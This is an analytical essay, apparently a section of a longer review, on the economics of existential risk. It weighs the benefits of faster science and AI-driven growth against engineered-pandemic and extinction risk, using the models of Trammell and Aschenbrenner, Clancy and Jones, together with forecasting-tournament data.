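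In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, the annual risk to humanity's survival is 0.1 per cent today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65 per cent chance of surviving. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the formula for a delayed defence, freezing technology for ten years would lower it by about 0.6 points. These figures are not forecasts, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the values to make the illustration clear.

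Their argument does not favour leaving technology unregulated, either. Growth makes people safer in the second model largely because richer societies regulate more strictly.

### When faster growth does not help

The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, the danger falls too slowly even under the best policy, and catastrophe is eventually certain. Survival is possible only if extra consumption loses value faster than that, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the evidence suggests. If it loses value more slowly, faster growth can bring the catastrophe closer.

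Protection also has to speed up when technology does. Suppose the yearly danger after t years is A/(1 + t)², where the denominator reflects treaties and safety tools that improve on a schedule research cannot change. If advancing technology makes A grow as (1 + t)^k, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only when k is below 1. A small increase in k that takes it past 1 therefore makes eventual catastrophe certain.

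Governments may also fail to buy the safety that their citizens can afford. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could prevent risk from falling. In an online discussion titled *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader objects that countries afraid of conquest may pay for dangerous weapons no matter how rich they are. This objection seems serious to me because the model has a single planner and so leaves out rivalry between states.

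The case for speed is weaker still if the danger comes from doing new experiments. When each experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the same experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, and never doing them is safest. If experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once, faster growth can raise the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good policy can reverse this effect, but their result depends partly on the assumption that one safety measure protects against every experiment. That is true of testing sewage for viruses but not of safety equipment that each laboratory has to buy.

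The latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that this rate can be finite when faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous. In that case, a moderate slowdown could make people safer, though a permanent halt would not.

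### How much safer would science have to make the world?

Clancy asks whether better science could reduce the danger of engineered pandemics enough to make up for bringing that danger forward. Whether gains in income and health outweigh the danger is a separate question. In the model, the time of perils has about a 2 per cent chance of ending each year, for instance because AI transforms society, so it lasts roughly fifty years on average. With an extra year of scientific progress, the time of perils starts a year earlier but does not end earlier.

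People therefore face one more year of danger on top of about fifty. To offset this, the extra progress would have to cut the yearly risk of extinction by about one-fiftieth, or 2 per cent, for the whole period.

Clancy compares this with science's effect on ordinary mortality. World life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about 0.34 years annually. If science accounts for 56 per cent of the rise, a year of science adds 0.19 years of life, equivalent to a fall of about 0.26 per cent in the death rate. To offset the extinction risk it adds, science would have to be nearly eight times as effective against extinction as against ordinary causes of death. By the same reasoning, a one-year pause in science would slightly lower the risk of extinction in this model, even though it would also delay defences.

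This conclusion depends on the assumption that science cannot end the time of perils. If defensive research ends it, an extra year of progress makes the period both start and end earlier, and people face no additional danger. Progress that also shortened the period would make people safer. Clancy's results differ from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's largely because they make different assumptions about whether science can end the period.

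Clancy gives some reasons why science could help more than the 0.26 per cent figure implies. New techniques are usually expensive and need large teams, and most people don't want to cause mass death. Defenders can recruit openly and raise money, while terrorists have to work in secret with fewer people, so defenders should usually get the newest technology first. This argument is much weaker when applied to governments that develop weapons.

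Researchers also turn quickly to new threats. Funding at the NIH institute for infectious diseases rose sharply in response to AIDS in the 1980s and again in the 2000s, when officials feared bioterrorism. After May 2020, about 5 per cent of new scientific papers were about covid-19. The disease also drew more clinical trials than would be expected for its potential death toll, based on past research on other diseases.

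The tournament's forecasts are consistent with defences eventually catching up with the threat. The experts' answers imply that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1 per cent of humanity will rise to 0.41 per cent between 2030 and 2050, then fall to 0.13 per cent later in the century. The superforecasters expect it to fall only from 0.06 to 0.05 per cent. Neither group said how much of the fall would come from science.

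The responses to AIDS and covid-19 came after people had started dying. A pathogen that could kill everyone might leave no time for such a response. However, the forecasters thought humanity was much more likely to survive an engineered pandemic than to be wiped out by one.

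## Do the benefits of science outweigh the biological dangers it may bring?

A pause in science might make people slightly safer, but it would also cost them income and health. To weigh these effects in one calculation, Clancy imagines that the whole world stops doing science for a year and then resumes. Later generations are a little poorer and die a little younger, but the time of perils, when small groups can cause mass death with engineered viruses, starts a year later.

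Clancy asked this question because he ran a programme at Open Philanthropy, a large funder, that paid for ways to make science more productive, and some colleagues worried that faster science might do more harm than good. He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the programme might have spent its money on something else if the answer had been unfavourable, but it would not have tried to obstruct science.

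### A parent's choice

Clancy starts with a parent whose child will be born just as the time of perils begins. From then on, everyone has an extra chance d of dying each year. The parent cannot prevent this era but can pause science to delay it by one year.

Let U be the wellbeing of a whole life. An extra year of danger costs the child dU on average. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the full cost is 2dU. The benefits of science arrive slowly, and only the grandchild lives to enjoy them. If science raises lifetime wellbeing by a share x through income and a share y through health, the benefit is about (x + y)U. Cost and benefit are equal when

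d = (x + y) ÷ 2

Clancy counts a year of healthy life today as 2 units of wellbeing and adds the logarithm of any growth in income. A year of science raises later incomes by 0.25 per cent, which adds 0.0025 units a year, so x is 0.0025/2 = 0.125 per cent. By the earlier calculation, a year of science also lengthens life by 0.261 per cent, so y is 0.261 per cent. With these values, the benefits of continued research equal its expected harm when the extra danger is about 0.2 per cent a year. If the danger is below this break-even risk, the parent should let science continue.

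A parent who also cares about great-grandchildren would accept more danger, about 0.26 per cent a year. The danger would threaten three lives instead of two, but two generations would receive the benefits instead of one.

### Early dangers and late benefits

The full model covers everyone in the world and adds up wellbeing over all future years. Clancy assumes that technology raises income per head by 1 per cent a year, and that a pause in science eventually lowers this to 0.75 per cent for one year. He estimates that inventions that build directly on scientific papers provide 30 per cent of the value of technical progress, and that the pause would remove half of this. Inventions that build on science indirectly provide another 50 per cent, of which the pause would remove a fifth. The total loss is 15 + 10 = 25 per cent of one year's growth. He admits that the estimate of a half is somewhat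 arbitrary, and the estimate of a fifth seems no better supported.

This loss is much smaller than the 1.8 per cent of income in Jones and Summers's thought experiment, mainly because companies keep inventing things during Clancy's pause.

He credits half of the rise in life expectancy directly to science and half to economic growth. Science causes about an eighth of that growth, which adds about 6 percentage points and brings its total share to 56 per cent.

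These benefits take 74 years to arrive. Studies of research spending and of patent citations both suggest that about 20 years pass between a scientific discovery and the technology that uses it. Clancy adds a diffusion lag of 54 years, the time an invention takes to reach the average person in the world. He estimates this lag from how many years the world trails the countries where most inventions appear. World life expectancy in 2019, for instance, was about the same as American life expectancy in 1976. These lags average about 48 years for health and 60 for income, and he uses the midpoint.

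The danger would spread much faster than the benefits, since a virus released in one country could reach the others within weeks or months. Clancy assumes the time of perils begins after 15 years. People would then face an extra year of danger nearly six decades before the average person benefits from the extra year of science.

The model's 2 per cent yearly chance of ending the time of perils also covers any other break with past trends, such as the collapse of civilisation. The basic model leaves out any effect the pause has after such a break, which works like a discount rate of 2 per cent. Past trends have a 74 per cent chance (0.98¹⁵) of lasting until the danger begins, but only a 22 per cent chance (0.98⁷⁴) of lasting until the benefits arrive.

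### How much danger do forecasters expect?

Clancy takes the size of the danger from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which also supplied the pandemic forecasts used earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in 2022. Superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then joined mixed groups. At the end they saw other groups' forecasts and arguments. They could revise their answers at each stage. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers.

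The tournament's forecasters did not estimate d directly, so Clancy derived it from their answers. He first allowed for the chance that AI or some other disaster changes the world before a pandemic can happen, then looked for yearly risks that fit the answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The superforecasters' answers fit a 0.04 per cent yearly chance that an engineered pandemic kills more than 1 per cent of humanity, doubling to 0.08 per cent around 2038. The experts' answers fit a yearly chance that rises from 0.18 to 0.58 per cent around 2037.

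To estimate deaths from pandemics, he assumes that those killing between 1 and 10 per cent of humanity kill 2 per cent on average, and that larger ones short of extinction kill 20 per cent. Each person's yearly chance of dying then rises by 0.0021 percentage points on the superforecasters' figures and by 0.0385 points on the experts'. In a world of eight billion people, these increases mean an average of about 170,000 and 3 million extra deaths a year respectively, though most years would have none.

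### Returns in the two health models

Clancy compares a dollar spent on science with a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A return of 69 means the dollar for science does 69 times as much good. He calculates the return with two models of health.

| | Simpler health model | More realistic health model |
|---|---|---|
| Return with no added danger | 331 | 69 |
| Return with the superforecasters' danger (0.0021% a year) | 326 | 68 |
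| Return with the experts' danger (0.0385% a year) | 239 | 48 |
| Break-even risk | 0.1545% a year | 0.1315% a year |

On either group's forecast, science does much more good than harm. In the more realistic model, a pause would become worthwhile only if engineered pandemics caused about 10.5 million deaths in an average year, slightly more than the estimated 10 million excess deaths during the covid-19 pandemic in 2021. That break-even risk is about 63 times the superforecasters' figure and more than three times the experts'.

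In the simpler model, a one-year pause permanently lowers population growth, so many people are never born, and the model counts each of them as a loss equal to a living person dying early. The more realistic model fixes births at 130 million a year, so it counts only early deaths, and it lets gains in life expectancy shrink over time. Clancy prefers this model, in which the health benefits of science are worth about two-thirds as much as the income benefits. This is closer to Nordhaus's finding that the two were about equal.

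The returns differ almost fivefold between the models, but the break-even risks are close because the model with lower returns also has less harm. In the simpler model, people who die in the extra year of danger leave fewer descendants in every later generation. With fixed births, the harm ends when the last people who lived through that year have died.

The return of 331 seems too low, because the calculation removes 44 per cent of one year's fall in death rates, although Clancy credits science with 56 per cent. Using 56 per cent raises the return to about 400 and the break-even risk to about 0.18 per cent, which strengthens the case for science.

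These returns can't be compared with Jones and Summers's $5 to $20 per dollar, because Clancy divides by the world's spending on basic science alone, about $357 billion a year. He also uses logarithmic utility, so a dollar gained by a poor person counts for more than one given to someone with an income of $50,000.

The starting date of the danger matters less. If the time of perils began next year instead of in 15 years, the simpler model's break-even risk would fall from 0.1545 to 0.132 per cent. It would rise to 0.1835 per cent if better science also made the danger slightly smaller.

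### Adding extinction

These results treat a pandemic as a number of deaths. A pandemic that killed everyone would also prevent everything that might have come afterwards. To include this, Clancy subtracts another term from the value of a year of science:

dₓ × (1 − p) ÷ [1 − p(1 − dₓ)] × V

Here dₓ is the yearly chance of extinction during the time of perils, p is the 98 per cent chance that past trends continue for another year, and V is the value of the whole future after those trends stop. The fraction in the middle is the chance that humanity reaches that future if it survives the extra year. It is close to 1 on both groups' figures, so the extra loss is roughly dₓ × V.

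Clancy measures V in years of present world welfare, meaning the wellbeing of everyone alive today over one year. On the superforecasters' figures and the more realistic health model, a year of science is worth about 0.03 of these years, or eleven days. On the same figures, the extra extinction risk is 1 in 625,000 a year. This risk outweighs the benefit if the future is worth more than about 19,000 of these years (0.03 × 625,000).

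| Forecasts | Yearly extinction risk | Break-even value of the future, simpler model | Break-even value, more realistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1 in 625,000 | 90,964 years | 18,967 years |
| Experts | 1 in 4,375 | 472 years | 95 years |

Suppose a reader thinks the future is worth 1,000 years of present welfare. On the experts' figures, an extra year of danger loses the equivalent of 1,000/4,375 of a year, or 83 days, while the year of science is worth only about eight days, so this reader should want the pause. On the superforecasters' figures, the loss is about 14 hours and science is worth eleven days, so the same reader should want science to continue.

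The experts' threshold is easy to reach, particularly if people become richer. By Clancy's measure, a year in which everyone is ten times as rich as today is worth a little over twice as much as a present year, so 44 such years would be worth 95 present ones. Anyone who believes the experts and expects civilisation to last another century or two will probably favour a pause, unless they give much less weight to people not yet born. Someone who thinks humanity might survive for millions of years could favour a pause even if they accept the superforecasters' figures.

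The extra term is somewhat too large because it assumes that the danger begins now, whereas the rest of the model assumes it begins in 15 years. There is a 26 per cent chance that past trends will have stopped applying by then. Allowing for this raises the more realistic model's break-even values by about a third, to roughly 26,000 and 130 years, an increase that would change few people's minds.

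### Superforecasters or experts?

The answer now depends on which group to believe, because their estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of 143. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity, so changing one or two participants could have noticeably shifted the group's median. At least two of them put the chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1 per cent of humanity by 2100 at over 25 per cent, while the median was about 10 per cent.

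The extinction figures also received less scrutiny than the others. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the organisers kept the question about extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament to avoid spreading dangerous information, and asked it in separate surveys at the beginning and end. Williams also reports that the superforecasters generally gave lower risks than the biological experts. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' median estimate of the extinction risk by 2100 fell from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, while the experts' stayed at 1 per cent. If Clancy had used the superforecasters' first answer, their break-even value would be about 1,900 years instead of 19,000.

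Clancy prefers the superforecasters' estimates, partly because participants who were better at predicting other people's answers also gave lower risks of extinction. Among the experts, the fifth who were best at this put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1.1 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for the worst fifth. He also suspects that some people are pessimistic about everything. The third of participants who worried most about AI gave a 0.14 per cent chance that an asteroid, volcano or similar natural event would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The third who worried least gave 0.01 per cent, even though AI doesn't affect the risk of such events.

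His third reason is a set of earlier forecasts of biological attacks by particular groups. The middle of the experts' ranges implied 2.75 attacks between 2013 and 2022, but only one happened. This is weak evidence, because even with a true average of 2.75, the chance of seeing one attack or none was about one in four.

Evidence from after the tournament is mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the superforecasters and the experts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall. The superforecasters did worse on AI. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave chances of 7 to 20 per cent to the scores that language models went on to reach on three tests, while the experts gave 21 to 44 per cent.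 This matters because AI is one of the main reasons to expect biological danger to rise.

The superforecasters did better on a question closer to biology. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked people to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work and some could use AI chatbots. Of those with chatbots, 5.2 per cent completed all the main tasks. The median superforecaster had predicted 16 per cent and the median virologist 40 per cent. Overall, the newer evidence gives less reason than Clancy had to trust one group over the other.

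### If it is already too late

A pause delays the danger only if the danger depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet. The necessary knowledge may already be in published papers, and people may need only better AI to use it. In that case, the time of perils begins on the same date whether or not biologists stop work, and people only lose a year of science.

In Clancy's simpler model, the return to science is then 330 using the superforecasters' figures and 305 using the experts'. The return still falls as the danger rises, because fewer people survive to enjoy the benefits, but it stays positive at any risk short of certain death. Including the risk of extinction does not change this, since a pause no longer affects that risk.

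Clancy uses this case to estimate how likely faster science is to do harm. He gives the experts a one in four chance of being right. If they are right, he thinks there is an even chance that the danger still depends on new discoveries, and an even chance that faster science could not help end it. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 6 per cent.

He does not think this settles the matter, because a rare but enormous loss could outweigh frequent small gains. By his figures, a year of science is worth 0.03 years of world welfare and has a 6 per cent chance of adding the extinction risk that the experts estimate, so the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit once the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of world welfare. This calculation leaves out cases in which faster science lowers the risk. Including them would raise the threshold or remove it.

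Clancy concludes that funders should support faster science and reduced biological risk as two separate goals. He makes an exception for unusually dangerous research.

### If the world changes sooner

According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants last updated their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Progress in AI since then affects both the forecasts of biological danger and the 2 per cent chance that past trends stop applying.

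Clancy's 2 per cent combines yearly chances of 1.6 per cent for transformative AI, 0.3 per cent for another major break in economic growth, and 0.08 per cent for extinction from causes other than AI. The AI figure comes from a panel at Open Philanthropy, whose members gave chances between about 10 and 45 per cent that AI would match human abilities by 2043. He considers 2 per cent cautious because a higher rate counts against science, and the tournament's forecasts implied at most 0.7 per cent.

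Putting higher rates into the formula for his simpler model shows how much this matters:

| Yearly chance that past trends stop applying | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.155% |
| 3% | 0.064% |
| 4% | 0.029% |
| 5% | 0.014% |

If past trends have a 4 per cent chance of ending each year, and so an even chance of ending within 17 years, the break-even risk falls below the experts' forecast of 0.0385 per cent. On that forecast, the dangers of science would outweigh its benefits even without counting extinction. The danger would still have a 54 per cent chance of arriving before past trends end, while the benefits would have only a 5 per cent chance. On the superforecasters' forecast of 0.0021 per cent, the benefits outweigh the dangers at every rate in the table.

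Shortening the 74-year lag would have the opposite effect, raising the break-even risk. If technology reached the average person in 20 years instead of 54, the break-even risk at the 2 per cent rate would rise from 0.155 to about 0.23 per cent. AI might both shorten the lag and bring the break closer, but the model cannot connect the two.

### Forecasts since 2022

Newer surveys cover smaller disasters than the tournament did. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3 per cent chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent assuming that AI systems had gained several hypothetical abilities in biology.

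In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 per cent if AI helped many non-experts with difficult laboratory work. That estimate fell back to 0.4 per cent if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

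Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters a similar question about 2028. Their question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent before the forecasters learned how little the chatbots had helped novices in the trial, and 0.2 per cent afterwards. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. They still disagreed widely, and in the first survey the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent. The trial used models from mid-2025, and when the forecasters imagined a later trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, their median rose to 0.7 per cent.

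None of these percentages can replace d directly, because d also depends on how many people die. At 0.3 per cent a year, the average epidemic would have to kill 44 per cent of humanity to reach the more realistic model's break-even risk. At 1.5 per cent, it would have to kill nearly 9 per cent, or about 700 million people.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates deaths, but only from attacks by individuals acting alone. If AI gave substantially more help to people with some scientific training, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. That would mean about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or roughly 0.0001 per cent of humanity, far below even the superforecasters' figure for d. The estimate is higher in scenarios where AI can also help discover new viruses.

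The newer forecasts of present risk strengthen the case for continuing science. In 2022, the 14 biosecurity experts' answers implied a 0.18 per cent chance each year until 2030 of an engineered pandemic killing more than 80 million people. The newer medians, 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, are barely higher, even though they also cover accidents and use a death threshold 800 times lower. The people in the newer surveys are therefore less worried than the 14 experts were, unless almost every epidemic above the lower threshold would kill tens of millions.

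The forecasts that assume more capable AI move the result the other way, since they raise the estimated risk two- to sixfold. But if AI makes biology more dangerous, pausing biological research would do less to delay the danger, which makes the "too late" case more likely. Forecasts of epidemics that kill 100,000 people also provide little evidence about extinction. Whether the break-even future is 95 or 19,000 years still depends on two medians from 2022.

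## How much growth is it worth giving up for a lower chance of extinction?

Clancy's choice of logarithmic utility makes little difference when a year of science adds 0.25% to incomes. It matters more for technologies that might make people many times richer while putting everyone's life at risk. Whether they are worth the risk depends on how much people who already have plenty would gain from having far more.

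### How quickly extra income loses its value

Economists commonly write the wellbeing from a year of life as

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

Here c is consumption, and ū sets how much better it is to be alive than dead, with death counted as zero. The parameter γ measures curvature: when consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to half its previous level if γ is 1 and to a quarter if γ is 2. The formula is undefined when γ is 1, so economists use logarithmic utility, ū + log c, in that case.

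The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is

v = u(c) ÷ [c × u′(c)]

where u′(c) is the wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. Charles Jones, who wrote *Beyond GDP?* with Klenow, sets v at 6 for the average American in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. If today's consumption counts as 1, ū must then be 6 under log utility and 7 when γ is 2.

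| Consumption compared with today | Wellbeing, log utility | Wellbeing, γ = 2 | Value of a year of life (v), log utility | Value of a year of life (v), γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 times | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 13 |
| 10 times | 8.3 | 6.9 | 8.3 | 69 |
| 55 times | 10.0 | 6.98 | 10.0 | 384 |

Suppose someone can either stay at today's consumption or risk death for a chance at ten times as much. Under log utility, they should accept a risk of death of up to 28 per cent (1 − 6/8.3). With γ at 2, they should accept at most 13 per cent, and even for unlimited wealth at most 14 per cent, because their wellbeing can never exceed 7.

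### Why richer societies might choose safety

Jones first applied this reasoning to research in general, in *Life and Growth* (2016). In the simplest model, each generation decides whether to do research, which has a small chance π of killing them and otherwise raises their consumption by a share g. Research is worth the danger if, approximately,

g > v × π ÷ (1 − π)

With any γ of 1 or more, v rises as people get richer, so a generation eventually decides to stop research. Suppose each round of research raises consumption by 2 per cent and carries a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster. Starting from a v of 6, people with a γ of 2 would stop after about 55 rounds, when they are three times as rich. With log utility (a γ of 1), they would stop after about 700 rounds, when they are roughly a million times as rich.

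This model leaves out research that makes people safer. In a second model, scientists can work on ideas that raise consumption or on ideas that save lives, and a 1 per cent rise in spending on life-saving goods lowers the death rate by β per cent. As the economy grows, fewer deaths remain to be prevented, but each life becomes more valuable. If γ is greater than 1 + β, the second effect is stronger, and scientists and workers gradually move to life-saving work. Consumption keeps growing, but more slowly than it could. Over a range of plausible parameter values, Jones's 2013 draft of *Life and Growth* puts long-run consumption growth at between 33 and 79 per cent of the possible rate.

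Long-run GDP growth doesn't slow in this second model, because GDP includes life-saving goods. The model therefore supports changing what scientists work on, and only the first model supports stopping research.

Jones estimates β from American death rates, which fell by 1.2 per cent a year between 1960 and 2007 while real health spending rose by 4.1 per cent a year. If spending caused the whole fall, β is about 0.29, and safety should win whenever γ is above about 1.3. The economy has moved in the direction this predicts:

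- Health's share of American research spending rose from about 7 per cent in 1960 to about 25 per cent in 2007.
- Its share in a group of rich countries rose from about 9 per cent in 1991 to 16 per cent in 2006.
- Medical equipment and drugs accounted for around 4 per cent of American patents in 1963 and more than 13 per cent in 1999.
- Health spending took a growing share of GDP between 1971 and 2010 in all 16 rich countries with figures for both years.

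These trends fit the model but do not establish it. Jones acknowledges that health research may have followed health spending, which may have grown for other reasons. The figures also concern ordinary illness, and the fact that people buy more health care as they get richer does not show that they would give up research to avoid a catastrophe.

More direct evidence on γ comes from how the value of life changes with income. In this utility function, a 1 per cent rise in consumption raises the dollar value of a year of life by γ + 1/v per cent, which is about 1.2 per cent under log utility and 2.2 per cent when γ is 2. Two studies of the value of life over time found that it rose about twice as fast as income, which suggests a γ near 2. But a comparison across many studies found that it rose more slowly than income, and in Murphy and Topel's model it rises about 1.3 times as fast, which is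 closer to the result under log utility. A γ of 2 is plausible but far from certain.

### A technology that speeds up growth and might kill everyone

*The A.I. Dilemma* applies the same trade-off to a single technology. Jones supposes that advanced AI raises the annual growth rate to g but carries a yearly probability δ of human extinction. If a planner chooses to use it for T years, consumption grows by a factor of e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that consumption stays constant afterwards.

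One more year of use adds g to consumption and loses δ × v, since a share δ of the future disappears and each year of life is worth v years of consumption. The planner should therefore keep using the AI until

v = g ÷ δ

The size of the population and the discount rate cancel out, because they multiply the gain and the loss equally. Jones uses growth of 10 per cent a year and a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, which he says is invented. The planner then stops when v reaches 10:

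| Curvature | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log utility (γ = 1) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, g/δ is 5. That is already below today's v of 6, so the planner should never use the AI, whatever the curvature.

The value of 6 for v is uncertain. Jones's later work uses average consumption of $56,000, which lowers v to about 4.5 if a year of life is still worth $250,000. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the log-utility planner would then use the AI for 55 years and accept a 42 per cent chance of extinction, while the planner with γ at 2 would use it for seven years and accept a 7 per cent chance. A yearly risk of 2 per cent would no longer rule out using the AI. But the US Department of Transportation's newer value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, would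 raise v to about 6.3.

The model also assumes that growth stops without AI, which overstates the case for using it. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) added ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year. In the case that changed most, the best period of AI use fell from 37 years to 15, and in another the planner no longer used AI at all. This is because ordinary growth reduces the extra growth from AI and gives people a richer future to lose.

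### If the technology also lowers ordinary mortality

A second model in Jones's working paper includes ordinary growth of 2 per cent. The planner either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it, and the whole extinction risk comes at the moment of adoption. Without AI, 1 per cent of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk the planner should accept.

| Curvature | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the mortality |
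|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, the future is worth 325 units of wellbeing without AI and 341.7 with faster growth, so the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 per cent. Even unlimited consumption would raise the total only to 350. Faster growth combined with halved mortality raises it to 458, because people live twice as long on average and extra years do not lose value the way extra consumption does.

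The health gain accounts for almost all of the 29 per cent. By the same formula, a technology that halved mortality without changing growth would justify a 26 per cent risk of extinction. If AI raised growth to 10 per cent but cut mortality by only a tenth, the acceptable risk would be about 10 per cent. The higher figures therefore depend on a large fall in mortality, which Jones assumes but does not forecast.

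Jones later rewrote this second model for the version published in 2024. In slides from August 2025, he summarises the newer results: the tolerated risk is 2 per cent or less when γ is 2 or 3, but rises to about 25 per cent if mortality halves.

### How much to spend on lowering the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, supposes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks what people should pay to make it safer. If a statistical life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth

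0.01 × $10 million = $100,000

to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per head of about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or roughly 6 per cent of GDP. Jones compares this with the covid-19 pandemic, when Americans lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP limiting a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent, though he does not claim that this response was the best one.

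The $100,000 would be a fair price for removing the whole risk, but safety spending may remove only part of it. To allow for this, Jones derives the formula

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of GDP to spend, η is the percentage fall in risk from a 1 per cent rise in spending, δ is the remaining risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With cautious values, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent.

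Jones's full model gives much larger shares of GDP. In the main case, the risk over the next decade is 1 per cent, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would lower it to 0.75 per cent. He calculates that the country should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 per cent. The share falls to 8.3 per cent if a life is worth only $5 million. Across ten million random combinations of assumptions, the average share was 8.1 per cent, about two-thirds of the results were 1 per cent or more, and a third were zero.

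These shares seem too high on Jones's own assumptions. In the main case, spending a year's GDP would cost each person $85,000 and lower their risk of death by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth only $25,000 at $10 million per life. Even the first dollars spent, which reduce risk the most, return about 40 cents each. The mismatch appears to come from the units. The model uses ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk but, in effect, only one year to calculate the cost.

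Correcting this lowers the 1.8 per cent to about 0.18 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. In the main case, the best level of spending becomes zero for people who count only their own lives. But if the risk were 5 per cent, the lower of the median estimates in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the best level in the corrected model would still be about 8 per cent of GDP a year.

In the slides, Jones calls it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1 per cent of GDP, or about $100 billion. With about 340 million Americans and a value of $10 million per life, the benefits match that spending if it lowers the risk by 0.003 percentage points. Under the assumptions of the main case, it would lower the risk by only about 0.0012 points. To justify the spending, safety projects would have to be about two and a half times as effective as Jones assumes. It is quite possible that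 the best ones are, but nobody has measured their effectiveness. Counting lives in other countries would reduce how effective the projects need to be.

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* also argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more to prevent nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, even without giving special weight to the far future.

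### Other technologies

Jones's formulas are not specific to AI. With v at 6, a planner should reject any technology whose yearly extinction risk is more than a sixth of the yearly growth it adds. A field of research that adds 0.1 percentage points to yearly growth would justify a risk of at most 1 in 6,000 a year. All of America's growth, at 1.8 per cent a year, would justify a risk of at most 0.3 per cent a year. Houlden's result suggests that the true limits are lower when growth from other sources continues.

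This rule works best when people can end a danger by giving up the technology, and it fails when the danger lasts as long as technology stands still, the case Trammell and Aschenbrenner emphasise. It also assumes one planner for the whole world. If a single country stops while others continue, it loses growth but still faces most of the risk. Scientists also usually cannot say in advance how much growth a field will add or how dangerous it is.

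A larger v changes Clancy's results only modestly. Clancy in effect sets v at 2 for the average person in the world. In the parent's choice, raising v to 6 makes the income gains from science count for a third as much but leaves the health gains unchanged, so the break-even risk falls only from about 0.19 to 0.15 per cent a year.

People with the same γ can still disagree about a technology if their incomes differ. If γ is 2, v is 2.5 for someone who consumes half the American average and 13 for someone who consumes twice the average. The first person should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4 per cent in exchange for growth of 10 per cent a year, while the second should accept at most just under 0.8 per cent. A worldwide ban designed by people in rich countries could therefore be stricter than people in poor countries would choose.

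### Is extinction worse than the same number of separate deaths?

Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, since each person faces the same risk either way. So in his model, preventing cancer deaths can make up for a risk of extinction. He notes that many people think extinction is worse, and that their view could lead to stricter limits.

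In the second model, the extinction risk a person would accept falls in proportion to how much worse they think extinction is than the same number of separate deaths. When γ is 2 and mortality halves, someone who thinks the two are equally bad would accept a 29 per cent risk. The figure drops to 14.5 per cent for someone who thinks extinction is twice as bad, and to 0.29 per cent for someone who thinks it is a hundred times as bad, perhaps because of the generations who would never be born.

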